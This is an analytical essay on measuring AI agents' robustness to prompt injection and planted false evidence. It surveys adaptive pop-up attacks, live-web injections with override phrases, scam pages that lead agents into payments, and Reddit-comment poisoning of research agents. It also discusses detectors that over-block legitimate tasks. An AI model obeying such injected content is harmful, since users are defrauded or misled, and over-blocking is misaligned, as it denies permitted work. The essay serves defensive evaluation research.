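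Participants in the competition, like GPT-Red in its search tasks, could plant text in only one place, so the competition didn't test several pages that make the same false claim. False evidence that a person revised after each failed attempt might mislead a model far more often than the fixed pages in SearchGEO did.

### How repeated attempts add up

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but participants beat the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). The final results leave out four pilot scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they faced.

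If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. With $p = 0.005$, the formula gives $1 - 0.995^{324} \approx 0.80$, which predicts successful attacks in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, more than twice the actual number.

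The assumption of independence fails here because some scenarios were much harder than others. After the first success in an easy scenario, further successes there don't increase the number of scenarios beaten, and hundreds of attempts in a very hard one may all fail. Participants also chose where to spend their time, so attempts were spread unevenly. In the extreme case, a model that always fails in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% whether the attacker had one attempt per scenario or a thousand.

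The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. Saban's automated attacker couldn't learn this way, since it got no information from a failed run about what to change. Human attackers can, and some in the competition evidently did, as successes against several models rose sharply when participants found a method that worked and reused it. Over the whole competition, though, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of weaknesses to find.

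The formula alone therefore can't convert a per-attempt rate into a per-scenario rate. A tester has to repeat the attempts and count the scenarios in which at least one worked.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

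The 44% to 81% is higher than it looks, because many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the models they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was 50% or somewhat more. An attack developed against Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore about as likely to work on a different company's model as an attack on a robust model was to work again on its original target.

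Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on the strongest models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but the transfer rates alone don't establish this. If models simply differ in how strong an attack they can resist, an attack that works on the best model will also work on most of the others, whatever the reason it works. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model for use on the next.

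Groups of nearly identical attacks give better evidence of a shared weakness. The largest group contained 63 attacks that used one template with small changes of wording. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies. These models must have some vulnerability in common, though the competition can't show whether it comes from similar training data, similar training methods or something else. A company therefore can't count on a second model to catch attacks that work on the first.

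Because of the one-way pattern, a fixed test built from attacks that worked on weak models will make a strong model look almost immune. In SafeSearch, for example, cases that had fooled only a small model rarely fooled GPT-5-mini. To avoid helping real attackers, Dziemian and colleagues deliberately published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but failed on every closed model, so if none of them works on a closed model, that is not new evidence of its robustness.

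### Pop-ups revised to get past a defence

The competition tested models without added defences, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke work on text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that see web pages as screenshots. The malicious content is a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads to a file or page that the attacker controls, but the screenshot doesn't show the destination. The attack succeeds if, before any defence raises an alarm, the agent downloads the file, types into a fake sign-in form or grants a permission.

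The researchers made 180 such pages for each of two agents. One agent sees only the screenshot, while the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. In the adaptive test, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The researchers then ran the selected version three more times so that one lucky success would not inflate the result much.

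The table gives the ASR, in percent, for the three defences that made a noticeable difference on the fixed pages, and the average across all defences tested.

| Defence | Screenshot only: fixed | Screenshot only: adaptive | Screenshot and list: fixed | Screenshot and list: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (detector) | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
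| In-Context Defense (examples in the prompt) | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Average of all defences | 78.2 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 92.0 |

The adaptive attacks had average success rates of about 92%, but the fixed pages already succeeded about 80% of the time, so adaptation contributed less than the study's title suggests. Most of the defences did nothing to stop the fixed pages. Yet several of the same defences cut the success rate to nearly zero on VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly. An innocent-looking message was enough to get past those defences, even without revision by the attacker.

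Adaptive attacks affected SnapGuard the most. Its good score on the fixed pages was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity. That check detected the plain appearance of the test pages rather than the deception, so small visual changes could defeat it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the selected pages, without further revision, on agents running on two other models. Averaged over the defences, the pages succeeded in 84.1% to 94.7% of runs on agents that also receive the list, and in 83.9% to 92.2% on agents that receive only the screenshot. An attacker could therefore prepare a page on one agent and use it on another. But the original pop-ups had succeeded against the undefended Qwen agents about nine times in ten before any revision, so much of this success may reflect how vulnerable small models are to any such pop-up. The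 results don't show that the pages would work on a model as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers then retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero on both agents, from 91.5% and 87.0%. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one agent and 76.7% on the other, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers also measured the zero success rate on the same fixed pages they had used for retraining, and did not give the attacker another ten rounds to adapt to the retrained detector.

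### Figures from the developers' own tests

Developers publish some adaptive tests of their own in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tests its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Its cards also report tests of coding and computer use. Summaries that quote the results include *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, *Prompt Injection Robustness* for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the news site The Decoder for Claude Opus 5.

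| Model | Surface | Conditions | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Safeguards off | 55.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Safeguards on | 4.05 |
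| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks completely safe when writing code but very vulnerable when operating a computer. On computer use, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 86% after only ten, so this test too must have included scenarios that the attacker found very hard. The test may also have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

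A low attack success rate in one test doesn't establish that a model will resist attacks in another. In Anthropic's browser test, the rate fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6, but skill files beat Sonnet 4.6 in Saban's coding test. Sonnet 4.6 also did much worse in the later browser test in the table, where the rate was 55.41% with safeguards off. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had strengthened its attacker in the meantime, although the two browser tests may also have counted successes differently or used different safeguards. In the later test, the safeguards provided most of the protection.

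The zero for Claude Opus 5 is impressive, but with 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. That range also applies only to the attacker Anthropic used. On an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, The Decoder gives success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on that benchmark. However, if the 15 attempts are stored attacks from earlier competitions, nobody adapted them to these models. The results would then show how well the models resist repeated attempts, but not how well they resist an attacker who learns from each one.

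Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, while its scores on coding and computer use were between those of Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* stresses that resistance to injection had declined, and objects that the card mentions this quietly beneath a reassuring summary. Both accounts can be right if Simula is comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview. Resistance can evidently fall from one release to the next, so the figures for Fable 5 can't be assumed to apply to Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

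OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also vary with how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly from the user and 3.77% of the time on average when they were hidden in outside material. That average may cover a wide range. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes robustness scores from the original June card of 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to other services, and 0.910 for function calling, in which the model runs a developer's own tools. A developer who looked only at the connector score would therefore have missed a failure rate of about 9% for function calling on that test.

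Rates like these should also be reported with the number of attempts. VentureBeat describes a test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, by an outside company, Promptfoo. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent measurement. Jailbreaks come from the user, who can keep talking to the model. An attacker who controls a web page usually can't reply to a search agent, but can change the page and wait for the next visit.

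## Malicious content on the live web compared with content made for tests

Researchers, or language models working for them, wrote most of the malicious text in the tests described so far. How well those tests represent ordinary use depends on what people put on the web. Several groups have studied this by sampling search results, scanning archived pages for planted instructions and investigating individual scams.

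### Poor sources in ordinary search results

Dong and colleagues traced 4.3% of top search results to content farms and similar sites, but this is a rough estimate. GPT-4.1 invented the queries, one for each of 1,000 fictional users. It also judged the sites, a use of the model that Dong and colleagues call tentative. The figure is also weak evidence of deliberate attacks on AI systems, because content farms publish shallow articles to attract search traffic and can make money from advertising without trying to influence a model.

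Dong and colleagues also found that turning on search changed 46 of 1,000 answers to health questions, but they used a weak agent and difficult questions. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a home computer. The questions were obscure and had no settled answers, which made searches more likely to bring up poor sources. The shifts towards risky treatments often came after the agent read anecdotal blogs. The researchers don't describe a second run with search turned off, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the 46 changes.

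### Instructions already planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, including some from tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

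Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied further examples, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows the apparent aims of these injections, some of which have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping AI systems from collecting or reusing content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
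| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections come from website owners who seem to be defending their content against data-collection programs. Attempts to extract secrets, a common goal in benchmarks, are very rare. Promotion, the goal in SearchGEO, accounts for about a tenth of the total. The counts can depend heavily on a few sites. One website supplied 1,262 injections meant to make the model send users to a different address.

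About half of the injections are in HTTP headers, data that a server sends with a page. These injections would not reach a search agent that receives only the page's text.

Nearly all the injections (99%) are direct orders to the model to do something other than its task, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. They are this uniform partly because Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind. Their search would have missed the "direct attacks" that Geng and colleagues used in PIArena, which leave out such phrases, and false evidence, which contains no instructions. The 8 pages per million are therefore a minimum for one kind of content, and nobody has a comparable figure for fake reviews or fake studies aimed at AI systems.

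Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which had to summarise the pages. The closed models, such as GPT, followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models did so in 4.2% of runs. When the researchers removed the page's code and gave the models only plain text, which is closest to what many search agents receive, the rate rose to 8.0% for small models and was between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other groups. Removing the code may also have removed some of the injections, in which case the models would look more resistant than they are.

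These low rates agree with *BrowseSafe++*, which collected injections from live websites. Those injections worked on only a few percent of tasks until a program revised them. Typical injections on the live web are therefore weaker than the best ones in tests.

Injections can stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection in that copy. But Khodayari and colleagues started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so their sample over-represents long-lasting injections. When they visited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in the body of a page were gone. The number of malicious injections may have grown since the survey. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025.

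### Two campaigns aimed at agents

An average over thousands of injections can hide a few that criminals designed carefully. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, with hidden text saying that AI agents had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The visible page offered human programmers the same purchase. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden instructions for models to treat the fake address as the official one. Both sites were full of keywords meant to raise their search rankings.

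Zscaler tested the pages on agents running on 26 models. In the first test, the agent had a payment tool with no spending limit, and four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second, the agent had to identify which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake site when it was also given the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. A benchmark that always includes the official site would have missed both failures.

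All the failures took place in Zscaler's own tests, which used no real money, although Zscaler describes the results as evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, and Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier scams. Its report does not identify any agent outside the tests that paid.

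*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary stating that agents made unauthorised payments and users lost money, although no victim is known. Anyone who counted such entries to estimate how often agents are fooled would include this case.

Real failures are probably missing from such databases too. A user who buys a bad product on an agent's advice may never learn that the evidence was fake. The company that runs the agent may have a log of what the agent read and recommended, but it would have to know that the pages were false to recognise the failure. Surveys of the web can therefore establish that certain attacks exist, what they look like and roughly how common the recognisable ones are, but not how often they fool deployed agents.

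### Comments on pages that agents already read

An attacker can add a comment to a page that agents already use, such as a popular Reddit thread, instead of building a website and getting it into the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) considered this attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell Tech study. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can contribute, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same few pages often came up for many different questions on a topic.

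The researchers didn't post anything online. Their software waited for an agent to retrieve a chosen page in a real search and then added about 13 words to the snippet, praising an invented product or service. If the agent never retrieved the page, the attack failed. This lets them separate two things that SafeSearch and SearchGEO can't, since in those tests the planted page always arrives. If $E$ means that the agent receives the altered page and $M$ that its report names the invented product, then

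$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

The table gives the results, in percent, for an attack on one page per topic.

| Agent | Received the altered page | Named the product, if it received the page | Named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. That range appears in the middle column of the detailed results, so the success rate over all runs is lower.

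Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the target pages based on what the same agents had retrieved in clean runs, which an outsider can't do with a commercial product. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The researchers also controlled the wording of the search snippets, which a person commenting on Reddit can't do. When they removed this last advantage and added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, three threads per topic, the agents still named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs.

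After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then took 460 questions from real posts about supplements and simulated an attack promoting a nonexistent substance. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 cases and named the substance in 46, or 10% of all the questions. The moderators' account is evidence of real attempts, but the 10% comes from the simulation.

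Commercial agents may differ greatly in how exposed they are. On the 176 original questions, 12.1% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited were pages open to public contributions, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on either product without publishing false content. An agent may read pages it doesn't cite, so the 0.4% doesn't prove that OpenAI's agent ignores such pages.

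### Real health misinformation and fabricated versions

The most direct comparison of real web content and content made for tests is by Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 49 health questions from two public collections, in which human assessors had labelled real web pages as helpful or harmful. They added health pages that two of them and other colleagues had fabricated with language models, in six ways, for an earlier project. They gave six models one document at a time and checked whether each answer agreed with the medical evidence. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1's answers to neutrally worded questions that were correct.

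| Document shown to the model | COVID-19 questions | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Real helpful page | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Real harmful page | 70.3 | 37.7 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 83.4 | 62.9 |
| Harmful page, rewritten in another style | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 78.8 | 34.5 |
| Fabricated using harmful pages on other questions | 59.6 | 20.5 |
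| Fabricated using harmful pages on the same question | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| Fabricated from the question alone | 19.2 | 4.4 |

Documents fabricated from the question alone did far more damage than real misinformation, but paraphrased and rewritten pages did less. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that these pages have the same weaknesses as the ones they imitate. That can't explain why they misled the model less often than real harmful pages did. Perhaps the rewriting softened the false claims.

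Documents written from the question alone may work well because they address exactly what the user asked and take a clear side, while a real page may discuss the treatment only in passing or qualify its claims. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models find fabricated text more believable in general.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, includes this study and adds a second, in which five models judged scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from the news. Documents fabricated from scratch again did more damage than natural ones. This extends the finding to new tasks, but the two studies share an author, so a replication by another group would be useful.

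Real search results also contain helpful pages, which offer some protection. On the non-COVID questions, worded to agree with the truth, GPT-4.1 answered just 1.7% correctly when given only a document fabricated from the question. Adding one helpful page raised this to between 39% and 45%, depending on which document came first. Nearly all the answers were correct when eight of ten passages were helpful, but only about 4% were when eight were fabricated in this way and two were helpful.

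### Tests that are harsher or milder than the web

The tests are harsher than ordinary use in several ways. They show the model malicious content in every attacked case, while most real searches probably return none. The planted text also tends to be more effective than real text. The attack success rate fell slightly when Dong and colleagues gave the model that writes their planted pages a real web page as an example. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted comments were more fluent than real ones, but not by enough for a detector to tell them apart reliably.

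Fabricated documents may also reach a model more easily. In the health study, just under 80% of the documents were fabricated. When ranking software chose the ten most relevant passages for each question, more than 90% of those passages came from fabricated documents. A search engine that also considers a site's reputation might not favour them as much.

In other respects the tests are milder than the live web. SafeSearch plants a single page and keeps each type of attack separate, while the fake DeBank site combined hidden commands, false signs of trustworthiness and attempts to rank higher in search results. SearchGEO assumes attackers can't write on Wikipedia, although anyone can edit most of its articles. A comment added to a trusted page may be harder to dismiss than a new site with an unfamiliar name, but neither benchmark tests this.

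## What a single benchmark result can and cannot show

Claude-Sonnet-4.6 resisted all 264 attacks in SearchGEO, but such attacks might still work on it occasionally. If one in 200 worked, a test of this size would still record no successes about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect score should be reported with an error bar.

### How high the true rate could be

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is

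$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of cases. If no attack succeeds, $\hat{p}$ is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

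The exact method, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, still works when the count is zero. Its upper limit is the true rate at which $n$ independent cases would produce no successes only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

The table applies the exact method to results from earlier sections.

| Model and test | Successful attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
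|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6, SearchGEO | 0 of 264 | 0% to 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SearchGEO | 2 of 264 | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4, Saban's browser test | 0 of 140 | 0% to 2.6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6, fake agent skills | 0 of 18 | 0% to 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, fake agent skills | 17 of 18 | 72.7% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals a little too wide and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The choice makes little difference here, since for 0 of 18 the Wilson interval ends at 17.6% and the exact interval at 18.5%.

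It matters more whether the cases are independent. SearchGEO's 264 cases come from 44 questions, each paired with six versions of the attack. A model may resist all six versions of a question about password managers because it already knows several good ones, so the six results provide little more information than one. In the extreme case, Claude's score is effectively 0 of 44, and the upper limit rises from 1.4% to 8.0%. The limit is also 8.0% for any single version, such as the citation chain, because Claude was tested on each version only 44 times.

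Statisticians usually handle related cases by adjusting the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that the adjusted error can be more than three times the unadjusted one. The adjustment doesn't help with a perfect score, though, because it depends on differences among the results, and there are none.

Saban's result of 0 in 140 runs combines two models and includes four runs without an attack. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 had 80 attacked runs and GPT-5.4 had 56, so their separate upper limits are 4.5% and 6.4%.

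### Why more cases of the same kind don't help

These intervals apply to further cases like those in the test. For GPT-5.4-mini, the interval for ordinary recommendations ends at 2.7%, and the one for agent skills starts at 72.7%. Another thousand questions about password managers and health products would have narrowed the first interval without helping to predict the second.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what someone would need to know to predict performance in a new setting. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. They call the familiar setting the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. For any classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers,

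$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in the source and target settings, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of inputs in those settings. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the inputs differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of inputs in each setting, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any one classifier in the family can achieve, so it is large when no single classifier works well in both settings.

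Suppose a filter has a 1% error rate on the source, half the divergence is 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. Its error rate on the target is then at most 14%. If half the divergence is close to 1, the upper limit is near or above 100%, so it rules out little or nothing.

We could apply this to a search agent by treating it as a classifier that accepts or rejects a planted claim. The benchmark's attack success rate then estimates $\varepsilon_S$, but nobody can supply the formula's other terms. Measuring the divergence requires samples from the new setting, and a company has its users' questions but not the pages that attackers will write next month. The divergence would probably be large anyway, because even a simple classifier could distinguish a request for an OpenClaw skill from a question about air purifiers.

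Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a term for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

In this term, $m'$ is the number of samples from each setting, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. Even with $d = 1{,}000$, far lower than for a large language model, the term is about 5.6 when $m' = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

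*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring the remaining term, $\lambda$, usually requires at least some labelled examples from the target. Here, those would be attacked and clean cases from the new setting with known right answers. Anyone who had them could test the model on them directly.

The formula gives an upper limit on a model's error rate in the unfamiliar setting, so a high limit doesn't mean the model will fail. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 faced the same change from products to skills and recommended no fake skills. But a benchmark measures only one of the three quantities that determine the limit, the error rate in the familiar setting, so a low error rate there doesn't guarantee a low limit.

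### How a small share of hard cases changes the total

If a share $w_i$ of attacked queries comes from setting $i$, the overall rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{overall}} = \sum_i w_i \times \text{ASR}_i$$

Suppose 95% of the attacked queries that GPT-5.4-mini receives ask for ordinary recommendations, with an ASR of 0.8%, and 5% ask for agent skills, with an ASR of 94%. The overall ASR would be $0.95 \times 0.8\% + 0.05 \times 94\% \approx 5.5\%$, about seven times the benchmark's 0.8%, and the skill requests would account for 86% of the successful attacks. Even if only one attacked query in a hundred asked for skills, the overall ASR would be 1.7%, about double the benchmark figure.

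The small skill sample has little effect on this calculation. Using the lower limit of 72.7% instead of 94% gives 4.4%. The 95% and 5% shares matter much more, and they are invented. Chen and colleagues caution that their skill test isolates how the failure happens and doesn't estimate how common it is. The shares can also change quickly, because attackers choose which queries to target. If they learn that fake skills work and fake air purifiers don't, they will concentrate on skills.

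A benchmark's headline figure already combines results from different attacks. SearchGEO gives its six versions of the attack equal weight, although three of them almost never work on most models. GPT-5.4-nano has an overall attack success rate of 6.4%, but the rate is 22.7% for the citation chain, the version a well-informed attacker would use.

### When a simple filter gets a perfect score

Some benchmarks have become so easy that they can't distinguish a good defence from a better one. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a simple filter between GPT-4o and its tools. The filter is a language model that reads each tool's output alongside the user's task and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection. They used it unchanged on four benchmarks. All figures in the table are in percent.

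| Benchmark | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Tasks completed without attack, no filter | Tasks completed without attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| InjecAgent | 8.3 | 0.3 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8 | 16.3 | 72.8 | 64.3 |

The paper's summary reports perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the 16.3% result contradicts this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute that result to attacks that ask for something harmless, which the filter doesn't remove but the benchmark still counts.

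They then tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo. The stored attacks never got past the filter. Templates that disguised the injection as ordinary metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a language model that revised its attacks over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. Against PromptArmor, a competing defence, the stored attacks succeeded in 8% of cases and the full sequence of attacks in 75.5%. The gap between the two defences was 8 points on the stored attacks and more than 45 points on the full sequence.

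A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the tools the agent has chosen, then counts any use of it as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information the task requires, such as the amount due on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Fixing these injections and some overly strict scoring rules raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

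### Low scores from blocking everything

On τ-bench, a ready-made injection detector matched the filter's perfect ASR, but the agent using it completed only 6.9% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 51.7% without the detector. The detector also reduced the ASR on InjecAgent from 8.3% to 3.1%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so nobody could tell from that benchmark how much the detector interfered with the agent's work.

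Many benchmarks have this gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that 24 report only safety and just one explicitly measures how often the agent refuses legitimate requests. Most of these benchmarks' scores would not reflect Claude-Sonnet-4.6's rejections of OpenClaw.

In one case, a program that calls everything unsafe would beat real models. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

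$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \pi \times 1}{\pi + 1}$$

Labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

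### Results that nobody can repeat

Many published success rates are also hard to check. Saban looked at six papers on attacks against agents that operate a browser or computer, with headline rates as high as 98%. By Saban's count, four of the six combined a retired target model with unreleased attack texts. That count seems a little harsh, because Saban's table shows the target models as entirely unavailable for only one paper. The missing texts are the bigger obstacle, since none of the six papers released all of its attack texts, although one released the model that writes them.

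Saban's handwritten substitutes for these texts failed on newer models. The newer models may be safer, or the substitutes may be weaker than the originals, and nobody can tell which without the original texts. Headline figures also measure different things. One paper's 58.3% is the share of runs in which the agent started to follow the attacker, while the attack reached its final goal in 0% to 17% of runs, depending on the model.

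Saban wants researchers to release their attack texts or the models that wrote them. This would also help attackers, so Chen and colleagues share SearchGEO's full set of planted pages only on request, with people who agree not to put them on the web. This lets other researchers check the results.

### What a single benchmark is good for

Despite these problems, a fixed benchmark is an easy way to track progress. Researchers can run the same stored cases on every new model and compare the scores directly, which they can't do with live search results or a public competition. Saban's whole browser test runs from a single command. A bad score on one benchmark is also enough to establish a serious weakness, as with GPT-5.4-mini's 17 failures in 18 cases, whatever the model scores elsewhere.

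Model rankings can also be fairly stable, at least when the tests measure the same thing. Researchers compare rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a set of fixed tests with a test that generates new harmful requests. The correlation was 0.85 when the fixed tests also measured whether models refuse such requests, but −0.04 when the set also included tests of whether a model's output contains harmful language.

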